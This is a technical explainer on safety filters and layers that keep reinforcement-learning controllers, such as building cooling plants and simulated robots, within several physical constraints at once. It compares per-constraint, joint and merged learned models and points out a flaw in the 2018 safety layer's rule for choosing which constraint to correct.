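# Enforcing many safety constraints at once with one learned model

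## Safety signals, constraints and the step that corrects an action

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements from a physical system and repeatedly adjusts settings such as pump speed or motor torque. Most controllers must keep several measured quantities within limits while doing their main job. A cooling plant must hold temperatures and pressures below thresholds, a robot arm must keep its joint angles and torques within limits, and a car must keep a margin from obstacles. Engineers can write these limits into a control rule they design by hand, but a rule that a machine-learning program finds from data needs some other way to enforce them.

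One common safeguard is a step that checks each action before it reaches the plant and changes the action if it would break a limit. This step depends on a model of how actions affect the quantities being limited. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, trained a separate small neural network for each limit. They suggested that a joint model could cover several limits, but left open how a single network should handle more than a few. Real plants have many more limits. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, had to satisfy 24 limits on measurements and 59 on equipment settings when they used a learned controller to cool large buildings.

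### State, action and policy

In a plant that chills water and pumps it through a building, for example, a controller reads the sensors every few minutes. The list of readings is the state. The controller then picks an action, a list of numbers such as a pump speed and a target water temperature. The policy is the rule that maps the state to the action. Reinforcement learning is a way of finding a policy by trial. After each action, the learning program receives a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

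Luo and colleagues from DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane used a state of 50 measurements, recorded every five minutes, and an action with 12 components. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over each five-minute interval. In three-month trials at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building, the learned controller used about 9% and 13% less energy, respectively, than Trane's rule-based controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

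Dalal and colleagues use the term "safety signal" for a measured quantity that must stay within a limit. The plant in the running example has two safety signals. The supply water temperature may not exceed 45°F, a limit that Luo and colleagues also had, and the pressure in the pipes may not exceed 26 pounds per square inch (psi), a limit invented for the example. A constraint is the requirement that one safety signal stay within its limit.

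Limits on the action itself, such as a top speed for the pump, are easier to enforce because the controller can choose only from permitted settings. A safety signal results from the action, so the controller has to predict it before acting. Penalties in the reward do not remove that need because, as Dalal and colleagues point out, a learning program has to break a constraint many times before it learns from the penalties to avoid breaking it.

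### Limits at every step and limits on average

"The pressure must stay below 26 psi" can be a demand on every single reading or on a whole run of the plant. The every-step version requires, for each safety signal i and each time t,

cᵢ(sₜ) ≤ Cᵢ,

where cᵢ(sₜ) is the value of the signal in state sₜ and Cᵢ is its limit. The average version belongs to the constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning with constraints. There each step carries a cost kᵢ, for example 1 if the pressure is too high and 0 otherwise, and the policy has to satisfy

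E[ Σₜ γᵗ kᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ.

E is the average over many runs, aₜ is the action, dᵢ is the budget for constraint i, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

A policy can meet a budget for average violations and still break the every-step constraint. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps, with no discount (γ = 1) and a budget of 5 violations per run on average. A policy that exceeds the pressure limit in 4 steps of every run meets the budget. So does a policy that completes 99 runs without a violation and then spends 400 steps of the hundredth above the limit, because its average is also 4. Such violations may be acceptable for a temperature that affects only comfort, but often are not for pressure. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives pressure in chemical plants and reactors as a case where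 a single excess may cause an explosion. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) similarly objects that an average over starting states still permits some of those states to be unsafe.

Other versions lie between these two. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven, including a cap on the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. They also use the fact that the probability of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations. A budget of 0.01 expected violations per run therefore keeps the chance of any violation at 1% or less. But capping that chance at 1% doesn't keep the expected number within 0.01. The policy with one disastrous run in a hundred has a violation probability of 1% and an expected count of 4. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes that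 the two formulations are not equivalent. A limit on expected violations is equivalent to the every-step version only when the budget is zero. *FISAR* (2020) makes that conversion by counting violations and allowing none.

Whether researchers require a constraint to hold at every instant or only on average depends on the field and on convenience. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024), most constraints in power networks have to hold at every instant, but some studies relax voltage limits into averages because averages are easier to train with. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that aim to satisfy every-step constraints only after training from methods that aim to satisfy them during training too.

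### Correcting an action

A safety filter is any step that changes a proposed action as little as possible so that the constraints hold. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, place it between the controller and the plant and add that it should not change actions that are compatible with safe operation. A safety filter that is the last layer of a policy network is called a safety layer.

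To find a small change that works, the filter needs the sensitivity of each safety signal, which is how much the signal changes per unit change in each component of the action. If one more unit of pump speed lowers the next temperature reading by 1°F and raises the next pressure reading by 2 psi, the sensitivities to pump speed are −1 and +2. Sensitivities usually vary with the state, so researchers train a sensitivity network, a neural network that takes the state and outputs the sensitivity of one or more signals.

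With K constraints, the correction is the solution of

minimise ½‖a − a₀‖² over a, subject to bᵢ + gᵢ · a ≤ Cᵢ for i = 1, …, K.

Here a₀ is the proposed action, a is the corrected one, and ‖a − a₀‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all its components. The list gᵢ holds the sensitivities of signal i, and bᵢ is the model's prediction for that signal when the action is zero (Dalal and colleagues use the current reading instead). Minimising a quadratic quantity subject to linear inequalities is called a quadratic program, and this one has a single best solution whenever at least one action satisfies all the inequalities.

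Quadratic programs remain the common choice for filters of this type, as Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) observe in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) proposes one for data-centre cooling. Luo and colleagues instead generated up to 100,000 candidate actions at each step, discarded those for which their network predicted a violation, and chose among the rest mainly by predicted energy use. They did not try to stay close to a proposed action.

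In a simple example of the quadratic program, the action has one component, the pump speed a, on a scale from 0 to 10. The model predicts a temperature of 50 − a and a pressure of 10 + 2a. The temperature limit of 45 requires a speed of at least 5, and the pressure limit of 26 requires a speed of at most 8. The permitted speeds are therefore 5 to 8, and the filter moves any proposed speed outside that range to the nearer end.

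| Proposed speed | Corrected speed | Active constraint | Temperature multiplier | Pressure multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | temperature | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 8 | pressure | 0 | 0.5 |

A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the corrected action and so shapes the correction. Its Lagrange multiplier λᵢ measures how strongly it does so. The corrected action equals a₀ − Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ, and an inactive constraint has a multiplier of zero. For the proposed speed of 3, this gives 3 − 2 × (−1) = 5. The multiplier is also the rate at which half the squared change in the action grows as the constraint tightens. If the temperature limit drops by a tenth of a degree, the corrected speed rises to 5.1 and half the squared change grows from 2 to 2.205, an increase close to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

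With two action components, two constraints can be active together, and correcting for one alone can break the other. The example now has a second component, extra chiller output, which lowers the temperature by 1°F per unit without affecting the pressure, and the pressure limit is reduced to 16 psi. A proposed action of pump speed 3 and no extra chilling gives 47°F and exactly 16 psi, so only the temperature violates its limit. The smallest change that corrects the temperature raises both components by 1, but this increases the pressure to 18 psi. The program with both inequalities leaves the pump at 3 and sets the extra chilling to 2. Both constraints are then active, with multipliers of 2 for temperature and 1 for pressure.

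A state is feasible if at least one available action satisfies every constraint. If a hot afternoon raises the predicted temperature to 54 − a in the single-pump example with the 26 psi limit, the temperature limit requires a speed of at least 9 while the pressure limit still allows at most 8, so the program has no solution. A single constraint can also make the program infeasible if the equipment is too weak. At 56 − a, the temperature limit alone requires a speed of at least 11, but the pump's maximum is 10. Autenrieb and colleagues derive an exact feasibility test for this case of one linear constraint plus bounds on each action component, partly because general-purpose solvers do not directly distinguish their own failure from a problem with no solution. *SafeSpace* (2026) states that the corrected action varies continuously with the state provided that some action satisfies all the inequalities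 strictly, with room to spare. At 53 − a, only a speed of exactly 8 is allowed, so this condition fails even though the state is still feasible.

Luo and colleagues encountered infeasibility in a working building. In some control intervals, no candidate action passed their checks, which they traced to conflicting constraints. The rule-based controller took over whenever this happened, and the team worked with Trane to revise the constraints. Some of these conflicts came from how people had written the limits, but conflicts can also come from the physical situation, as with drones in close traffic.

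A filter that looks one step ahead can also act too late. A heavy vehicle cannot stop at once, so it may be within every limit and already unable to avoid breaking one. Barrier functions start the correction earlier. A barrier function h depends on the state and is positive where the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) require the controller to keep dh/dt ≥ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. This lets h fall quickly far from the edge, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. For a controller that acts in steps, Zhao and colleagues give a version equivalent to h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η)h(sₜ), with η between 0 and 1. If h is the number of degrees below 45°F and η is 0.25, a margin of 4 degrees may shrink to 3 in one step, but a margin of 1 degree only to 0.75. In the systems that Ames and colleagues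 treat, the action enters the rate of change linearly, so the barrier inequality is linear in the action and fits into the same quadratic program. The guarantee holds only if every state concerned has an available action that satisfies the inequality. Kim and colleagues say the main difficulty is constructing such a function when the actuators have limits.

### Four meanings of "one model"

"One model for many constraints" can mean one network with an output for each signal, one merged signal, one cost critic with many outputs, or one policy trained under many constraints. The following sections cover all four. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another, because the models learn different quantities and fail in different ways.

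A joint model is one network that predicts several safety signals, or their sensitivities, from shared internal features. Luo and colleagues built a similar network with 25 outputs, one for energy and one for each of the 24 limits on measurements. Each limit's output predicted the highest or lowest value of that measurement over the next 15 minutes. Early versions often ignored the action and predicted from the state alone, but their errors were still small because the settings in the historical records hardly varied. The team therefore tested how the predictions changed when one setting changed, and compared the result with what cooling engineers expected. A network that divided its outputs into groups, each with its own selection of inputs, agreed with the engineers much better than one that fed the same inputs to every output. Prediction error sometimes rose during this work. Accuracy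 on recorded data is thus weak evidence that a joint model has the right sensitivities, which a filter that solves the quadratic program relies on. The team compared the networks only in these offline tests, because the live trials were too short to run rival networks side by side.

A merged signal is a single number computed from several safety signals, such as the smallest of their margins, and treated as one constraint. If the plant is 1 degree below its temperature limit and 3 psi below its pressure limit, and one degree counts as much as one psi, the merged signal is 1. The network has less to learn and the quadratic program has only one inequality, but that inequality contains no information about pressure until the pressure margin becomes the smaller one. Some designs define a merged signal but still enforce separate constraints. In one filter that Kim and colleagues review, the barrier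 function is the smallest margin along a predicted emergency manoeuvre, but the quadratic program imposes a separate inequality for each point it checks.

A cost critic is a network that predicts how much constraint cost a policy will accumulate from a given state, and it can have one output per constraint. Future cost depends on both the plant and the policy, unlike the sensitivity of pressure to pump speed, which depends only on the plant. The correct prediction therefore changes each time training changes the policy. Zhao and colleagues describe filters that use such a critic to reject or adjust actions, and they warn that errors in the critic weaken the safety guarantee.

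The last meaning of "one learned model" is a single policy trained under many constraints. In the usual method, which Kushwaha and colleagues set out, the training program subtracts Σᵢ λᵢkᵢ from the reward at each step, where kᵢ is the cost for constraint i and λᵢ is its multiplier. The program raises λᵢ while the average cost for that constraint is over its budget and lowers it when the cost is under. Each multiplier is a single number for the whole task, whereas the filter computes new multipliers in every state. All the constraints act on the same policy parameters, so an adjustment that lowers the temperature cost may raise the pressure cost. Luo and colleagues expected that a policy network able to satisfy all their constraints would need careful tuning of such trade-offs, which was one reason they searched through candidate actions instead.

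## The 2018 safety layer: one small network for each constraint

Dalal and colleagues designed their safety layer for operators who have years of logs but cannot write down the rule behind the logged actions. This is common in data centres, where people and older software have both run the controls. Methods that judge a new policy's long-run safety from old data generally need to know the policy that produced the data. They avoided that requirement by modelling only how each safety signal changes in the next time step, given the current state and action. They argued that looking one step ahead, or a few, is enough in physical systems whose actions take effect quickly, but accepted that in other systems an action can cause trouble much later.

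*OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) placed a quadratic-program solver at the end of a policy network for a robot arm. The solver handled many constraints at once, but people had to write each one by hand. This is easy for limits on joint angles, because the action is the change in each angle, so an angle's sensitivity to its own action component is exactly 1. But nobody knows in advance how much a building's water temperature will respond to a pump. Dalal and colleagues therefore learned the sensitivities from data, and they also replaced the solver with a short formula.

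### A model that is linear in the action

The model for safety signal i is

cᵢ(s, a) ≈ c̄ᵢ(s) + g(s; wᵢ)ᵀa.

Here cᵢ(s, a) is the value of the signal one step after action a in state s, and c̄ᵢ(s) is its current value. The sensitivity network g has weights wᵢ, and the product g(s; wᵢ)ᵀa is the sum of the action's components, each multiplied by its sensitivity. In a given state, doubling the action therefore doubles the predicted change.

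The formula has no term for changes that happen without any action, so it predicts no change when the action is zero, even if a spaceship is drifting towards a wall with its engines off. Setting the limit some distance before the wall can compensate for this error, and Dalal and colleagues did so to allow for inertia.

To train the network they used a data set D of triples (s, a, s′), each a state, an action and the state that followed. Training looks for the weights that minimise

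Σ ( c̄ᵢ(s′) − c̄ᵢ(s) − g(s; wᵢ)ᵀa )²,

the sum over D of the squared differences between the observed change in the signal and the predicted change. They solved this problem separately for every signal, so the networks share nothing.

For each task, the data came from 1,000 episodes in which a simulated object started at a random place and took a random action at every step. An episode ended when time ran out or the object broke a constraint. Continuing to train the sensitivity networks while the policy was learning did not help.

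One hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough in every task, and the choice of architecture made little difference. Duplicating a network this small adds few parameters. In the task with the most constraints, the state has nine numbers and the action has three, so a fully connected network of this size has 133 parameters, and six such networks have 798.

### The correction in closed form

With this model, the smallest sufficient correction is the solution of the quadratic program from the previous section. Dalal and colleagues mention two general ways to solve it. One is to use an iterative solver like the one in *OptLayer*. If at most m of the K constraints can be active together, the other is to try every combination of m constraints and keep the best action that satisfies them all. They chose m = 1, which reduces the calculation to a formula.

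To derive it, write gᵢ for g(s; wᵢ) and a₀ for the action that the policy proposes. The Lagrangian of the program adds each constraint to the objective, weighted by its multiplier:

L = ½‖a − a₀‖² + Σᵢ λᵢ ( c̄ᵢ(s) + gᵢ · a − Cᵢ ).

Setting the derivative of L with respect to a to zero gives the expression from the previous section, a = a₀ − Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ. If constraint j is the only active one, the sum has a single term and a = a₀ − λⱼgⱼ. Constraint j also holds with equality, so c̄ⱼ(s) + gⱼ · a = Cⱼ. Substituting the expression for a and solving for the multiplier gives

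λⱼ = ( c̄ⱼ(s) + gⱼ · a₀ − Cⱼ ) / ‖gⱼ‖².

The numerator is the excess, the amount by which signal j would pass its limit if the proposed action were taken. Suppose a ball is at position 0.85, the limit is 0.9, and each unit of velocity moves the ball by 0.1 before the next decision. A proposed velocity of 1 would take the ball to 0.95, an excess of 0.05. The multiplier is 0.05 / 0.1² = 5, and the corrected velocity is 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which brings the ball exactly to 0.9.

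Any of the constraints could be the active one, so the layer uses the formula to compute a multiplier for each, replaces negative multipliers with zero, and corrects for the constraint with the largest. Dalal and colleagues note that this takes three lines of code and almost no computing time. The result is also differentiable almost everywhere, so gradients can pass through the layer to train the policy beneath it.

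### The largest multiplier can belong to the wrong constraint

The published proof that this rule finds the right action has a gap. The proof relies on the formula giving every inactive constraint a multiplier of zero, on the grounds that such a constraint is below its limit at the corrected action. But the formula uses the excess at the proposed action, where the same constraint may be over its limit. Several multipliers can therefore be positive when only one constraint is active, and the largest may belong to an inactive constraint.

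This goes wrong in the following example, which is not from the paper. The action has one component, the policy proposes 0, and two constraints are over their limits.

| | Constraint 1 | Constraint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.1 |
| Excess at the proposed action | 1 | 0.05 |
| Actions that satisfy the constraint | −1 or less | −0.5 or less |
| Multiplier (excess ÷ squared sensitivity) | 1 | 5 |
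| Multiplier × length of the sensitivity vector | 1 | 0.5 |

The right action is −1, which satisfies both constraints, with only constraint 1 active. The published rule corrects for constraint 2, whose multiplier is 5, and gives an action of −0.5. Signal 1 is then still 0.5 over its limit.

The choice depends on the units of the signals. Multiplying a signal by 10 multiplies its excess and sensitivity by 10, which divides its multiplier by 10. If signal 2 had been in millimetres instead of centimetres, its multiplier would have been 0.5 and the rule would have corrected for constraint 1. In a cooling plant, converting a pressure from psi to kilopascals divides its multiplier by about 6.9 and could change which constraint the layer enforces.

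Choosing the constraint with the largest value of λᵢ‖gᵢ‖ fixes the rule. This product is the distance from the proposed action to the nearest action that satisfies constraint i on its own, and it does not depend on the signal's units. If constraint j is the only active one at the right action, then that action is the nearest one that satisfies constraint j. It also satisfies every other constraint, so no other constraint can have a larger distance, and the fixed rule selects constraint j.

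The fault probably did no harm in the 2018 experiments, because all the signals in a task were distances to walls in the same unit, and a unit of action should move the object about equally far in every direction. It could do harm in a plant where the signals include both temperatures and pressures, which have different units.

### Four tasks with walls

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks in a physics simulator. In each task, an object had to reach a target without touching the surrounding walls.

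| Task | The action sets | Constraints | Gap between limit and wall | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-1D | velocity (1 component) | 2 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Ball-3D | velocity (3 components) | 6 | 0.1 | 30 s |
| Spaceship-Corridor | thrust (2 components) | 2 | 0.05 | 15 s |
| Spaceship-Arena | thrust (2 components) | 4 | 0.05 | 45 s |

The ball moves in an interval or a cube with sides of length 1 and follows a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. Its reward rises as it nears the target. The spaceship flies between two parallel walls 1 unit apart or inside a diamond of four walls. Its only reward is 1,000 points for reaching a fixed target. The ball tasks represent processes such as heating, where the action sets the rate of change directly. The spaceship tasks represent processes such as pumping water or moving an arm, where the action is a force on an object with inertia.

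Dalal and colleagues trained the policy with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common reinforcement-learning method whose network outputs an action directly. They compared plain DDPG, DDPG with the safety layer, and DDPG with reward shaping, here a penalty for coming too close to a wall. The penalty was 1 point in the ball tasks and 1,000 in the spaceship tasks. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, from 0.08 to 0.23, and kept the best one for each task. They ran each method 10 times with different random seeds and followed each training episode with a test episode.

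With the safety layer, no test episode ended at a wall in any run of any task. Reward shaping left a substantial share of episodes ending in violations at every width, and no width worked best across tasks. The layer also sped up learning. In both spaceship tasks, plain DDPG never found a reasonable policy and reward shaping made the returns worse, while DDPG with the layer learned quickly. The layer let the ship wander until it found the target. Without it, the ship seldom reached the target because hitting a wall ended the episode, so it had little reward to learn from.

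The result is strong for these tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The layer enforced a limit set inside the wall, while only reaching the wall itself counted as a violation, so moderate errors in the model did not cause violations. The layer also started with 1,000 episodes of experience, some of which could end in violations, while reward shaping had no such preparation. Corners could have broken the assumption that only one constraint is active at a time, since a ball near an edge of the cube may have to stay away from two walls at once, but Dalal and colleagues report that corners caused no trouble.

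Dalal and colleagues also found that a lower prediction error did not always give a better safety layer. In one variant of the data collection, they drew one random action per episode and held it throughout, instead of drawing a new action at every step. The networks then predicted the signals more accurately, but the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that the layer's performance depends on how widely the agent explores during data collection.

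The geometry of Ball-3D suggests one way this could happen, though they do not discuss it. A ball that keeps the same action soon moves in the direction of that action. The training data then contain only actions that point the way the ball is already moving, and the network can fit them perfectly even if its sensitivities in every other direction are wrong. The safety layer needs correct sensitivities in those directions to turn the ball aside. Luo and colleagues met a similar problem in their cooling plants, where a network could predict well while ignoring the action.

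### The remark on joint models

The assumption that only one constraint is active at a time fails in systems where several limits meet. For such systems, Dalal and colleagues suggested modelling constraints jointly, for example by treating the minimum of two wall distances as a single constraint. In experiments they called rudimentary, they grouped two constraints into one in the simplest task and got results similar to those without grouping. They wrote that modelling more than a few safety signals with a single network was "a topic requiring careful attention" and left it for future work. They didn't explain why it required care, and they reported no experiment in which a larger joint model failed.

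The remark covers two designs that affect the correction differently. Merging signals leaves fewer constraints, which helps keep the one-constraint formula valid. A single network that outputs separate sensitivities for each signal leaves all K constraints in the program, and as many of them can be active together as before, so the correction is no simpler. For Ball-3D, such a network with 10 shared hidden neurons and 18 outputs would have 298 adjustable numbers instead of 798. It might also learn features that are useful for several signals.

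The small experiment therefore tests only an easy case of merging. The two walls of Ball-1D are at opposite ends of an interval, so a ball close to one is far from the other.

### Whether a linear model is enough

Dalal and colleagues had first tried a network that takes the state and the action together and predicts the signal directly. Such a network can represent effects that are not proportional to the action, but it gives no formula for the correction. So they searched for a safe action by gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps, on an objective that penalised violations. This corrected unsafe actions, but it required a search at every decision, a hand-tuned penalty weight for each constraint, and careful step sizes, because the signal responded much more strongly to some action components than to others. The search could also stop at a solution that was only locally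 optimal.

*Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints*, a 2021 workshop paper by Quint, Howell and colleagues, compared the linear model with a nonlinear one in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots avoid hazards. The two networks' architectures differed only in their outputs. On data from an unsafe policy, the linear model flagged 74%, 69% and 74% of the violations for three robots. The nonlinear model did modestly better, flagging 76%, 70% and 80% and raising fewer false alarms. Both models missed at least a fifth of the violations for each robot.

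The two layers differed more when the team used them during training, without any data collected beforehand. With the linear layer, policies became so cautious partway through training that some could take no useful action. With the nonlinear layer, policies kept most of their performance in two of three tasks, while in the third their performance collapsed and then recovered. Quint and colleagues suspected that the linear layer made excessive corrections because it fit the constraint poorly. Their nonlinear layer lowered the rate of violations by about 10% or more compared with no layer, but it needed far more computation. Its worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and the team stopped the search after 200 milliseconds per action.

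This was a harder test for the linear model than the one it was built for, partly because it had no earlier data. The signal it had to predict was also less informative. A robot's distance from a wall shrinks as it approaches, so the current reading is a useful starting point for predicting the next one. Safety Gym instead reports a cost of 1 when the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise, so the reading is the same one metre from a hazard and ten metres away. Quint and colleagues therefore removed the current reading from the linear model and had it predict the cost without it.

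Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, also used a 0-or-1 cost, in six tasks from robot control to driving. On a task that limits a four-legged robot's speed, the linear layer reduced the share of unsafe steps from 95% to 13%. It hardly helped on a navigation task among hazards, where the share was 5.2% with the layer and 5.4% without it. They blamed errors in the linear approximation and the layer's reliance on a one-step prediction. Their alternative, the unrolling safety layer, reduced the share to 0.6% on the speed task. It uses a cost critic, adjusts each action in up to 20 small steps, and took about three times as long per decision as the linear layer.

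The improvement cannot be credited to nonlinearity alone, because the unrolling layer also covers more than one step and Zhang and colleagues penalised predicted cost while training the policy. When they removed that penalty and kept only the nonlinear correction, 39% of steps on the speed task were unsafe, three times the figure for the linear layer. But on a drone path-following task, the correction alone left fewer than 1% of steps unsafe.

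In their safe reinforcement learning benchmark, *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran both layers on nine robots that had to reach goals among eight hazards. The table gives the average cost per episode at the end of training, where a lower cost means safer behavior.

| Robot | Action components | No layer | Linear layer | Unrolling layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
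| Swimmer | 2 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| Arm, 3 joints | 3 | 23.9 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
| Drone | 4 | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Hopper | 5 | 7.3 | 8.9 | 8.2 |
| Arm, 6 joints | 6 | 15.0 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
| Humanoid | 6 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 9.3 |
| Ant | 8 | 8.0 | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| Walker | 10 | 9.8 | 12.7 | 9.9 |

The linear layer was safer than the unrolling layer for every robot with four or fewer action components and less safe for the rest. For the ant, a four-legged robot, the cost with the linear layer was almost six times the cost with no layer. In *GUARD*, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the ant's strongly nonlinear dynamics. Each figure is an average of only two runs, so the small differences for the hopper and the humanoid may be chance, but those for the ant and the three-joint arm are too large to dismiss easily. Some of the safety came with worse task performance. The three-joint arm earned a reward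 of 4.2 with the linear layer and 19.9 without it.

These comparisons support a linear model for simple machines whose signals change smoothly, and give reason to doubt it for legged robots. They provide much less evidence about the effect of the number of constraints. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), an evaluation of methods for safe driving, combines all violations into one cost signal, and Zhang and colleagues likewise used a single cost for each task. With a single constraint, the 2018 formula is exact and the method doesn't have to choose between constraints.

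### Several constraints active at once

Some later work also assumes that only one constraint matters at a time. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a robot moving on a plane among several obstacles always has a safe action when it acts in discrete steps. The proof assumes that the obstacles are sparse enough for at most one to be critical at any moment.

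Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, dropped the assumption but kept the linear model and the separate networks. They simulated three agents that move on a plane towards their own targets and must not collide. Each agent has one constraint for each of the other two, which makes six in all, as in Ball-3D. A central filter receives the three proposed actions and corrects them together.

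The distance from agent A to agent B is also the distance from B to A, so the six constraints come in matching pairs, and both constraints in a pair become active together. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues noted that they could have simplified the networks for this reason, but they trained six, each with 10 hidden neurons, and so did not test a joint model. They used a standard solver for the full quadratic program instead of the closed form.

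Under normal conditions this filter allowed no collisions, in training or afterwards, across 10 runs of 8,000 episodes. When the team pushed the agents at random after each step, 57% of episodes reached states where the program had no solution and the filter could not correct the action. Collisions during training fell only from about 195,000 without a filter to about 112,000 with it. When episodes could start in unsafe positions, the program lacked a solution in 21% of episodes, and collisions fell from about 174,000 to 27,000. A second version of the filter let each signal pass its limit at a high penalty, so the program always had a solution. With the same six networks, it reduced collisions to about 4,000 in both settings.

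## Merging several signals into one: the minimum and its smooth version

Merging signals leaves only one constraint, so several can't be active at once. Dalal and colleagues merged the two wall distances in Ball-1D without harm, but the same merged signal fails in a similar task with larger steps.

### The minimum of two wall distances

An object moves in a corridor that runs from 0 to 1 and must stay at least 0.1 from each wall. An action a, between −0.5 and 0.5, moves the object from x to x + a. The merged signal is the smaller of the two wall distances, m(x) = min(x, 1 − x).

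At x = 0.45, a displacement of 0.5 moves the object to 0.95, leaving a distance of 0.05. The linear model predicts m(x) + g(x)a, where g(x) is the network's slope for state x. If the training displacements cover the whole range evenly, the least-squares slope is the average of aΔ divided by the average of a², where Δ is the observed change in the signal. From 0.45, Δ equals a for displacements up to 0.05, where the left wall is still nearer, and 0.1 − a for larger ones. The slope is then 0.0125 / 0.0833, about 0.15. The model therefore predicts a distance of 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.5, about 0.52, and the filter allows the move.

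| Position | Displacement | True distance afterwards | Merged model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | +0.5 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 0.45 | −0.5 | −0.05 (past the wall) | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | +0.5 or −0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | +0.3 | 0 | 0.13 |

The filter allows every move in the table, although each one breaks the limit. Two separate linear models make no error here. The distance to the left wall has slope 1 and the distance to the right wall has slope −1 in every state, so the models predict 0.95 and 0.05 for the first move. With these predictions, the filter shortens the displacement to 0.45, and the object stops at 0.9.

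The merged model fails because the minimum has a kink. As the displacement from 0.45 grows, the distance to the nearest wall rises with slope 1 and then falls with slope −1, but a model that is linear in the action has only one slope per state. At the midpoint these slopes cancel, so the fitted slope is 0. The model predicts 0.5 for every action and gives the filter no direction in which to correct. More data or a larger network would not help, because 0 is already the best slope. Smoothing the kink would not help either, because any signal that is symmetric between the two walls has a fitted slope of 0 at the midpoint.

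Training on tiny displacements alone would make the prediction at 0.45 worse. The slope there would be 1, so the predicted distance after the large move would be 0.95. *Control Barrier Corridors* (Arslan and Atanasov, 2026) describes the general problem. The distance to a single obstacle point is a convex function of position, so a straight-line extrapolation from the current position never overestimates it. If the extrapolated distance is safe, the real one is too. The minimum of several such distances is usually not convex, so this guarantee no longer holds.

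Smaller steps shrink the region where the fitted slope is wrong. Let r be the largest displacement and d the object's distance from the midpoint. The fitted slope has size 1.5(d/r) − 0.5(d/r)³ if d is less than r, and the correct size of 1 otherwise, so it is wrong only within r of the midpoint. One step can break the limit only from positions more than 0.4 − r from the midpoint. These two regions overlap only if r exceeds 0.2, so with smaller steps the merged model is exact wherever the filter might have to act. This may be why grouping did no harm in Ball-1D.

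Corners are harder because the kink lies close to the limits. Suppose an object in a square is 0.12 from both the left wall and the bottom wall, and the required distance is again 0.1. By symmetry, the fitted model gives each direction a slope of ½. The model therefore predicts that moving 0.05 towards the left wall and 0.05 away from the bottom wall has no effect, but this move leaves the object 0.07 from the left wall. Halving the step only halves this error.

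### A smooth version of the minimum

A barrier function limits how fast a margin may shrink at each instant, so it needs only the current slope and not a prediction for a whole step. The exact minimum has no single slope at a kink, however, and a controller based on it can switch abruptly there. Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, replaced the minimum of I barrier functions h₁, …, h_I with a smooth approximation called log-sum-exp:

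h(x) = −(1/κ) ln Σᵢ exp(−κhᵢ(x)).

The parameter κ is positive and sets how closely h follows the minimum. The slope of h is a weighted average of the slopes of the separate barriers, with weights

pᵢ = exp(−κ(hᵢ − h)),

which add up to 1. With κ = 2 and margins of 1 and 2, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The second margin gains weight as it approaches the first, and if the two are equal, each weight is 0.5.

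The sum in the formula is at least as large as its largest term, exp(−κ min hᵢ), and at most I times that term. Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ gives

min hᵢ − ln(I)/κ ≤ h ≤ min hᵢ.

The right-hand inequality makes the merged constraint safe, because if h is nonnegative, every separate barrier is nonnegative. The left-hand inequality limits how far h can fall below the true minimum.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution for Log-Sum-Exp Approximation*, used this merged barrier in the last layer of a policy network. Write F for the rate at which h changes when the action is zero, and g for the sensitivity of that rate to the action. The barrier condition is then F + g · a ≥ −α(h), and the smallest correction to a proposed action a₀ is

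a = a₀ + max( 0, −(F + g · a₀ + α(h)) / ‖g‖² ) g.

If g is zero, the layer leaves the action unchanged. The layer's correction is the 2018 one with its signs reversed, because it must keep a barrier function from falling too fast instead of keeping a safety signal from rising too far. F and g are weighted averages over all the constraints, so the layer does not choose one to correct for.

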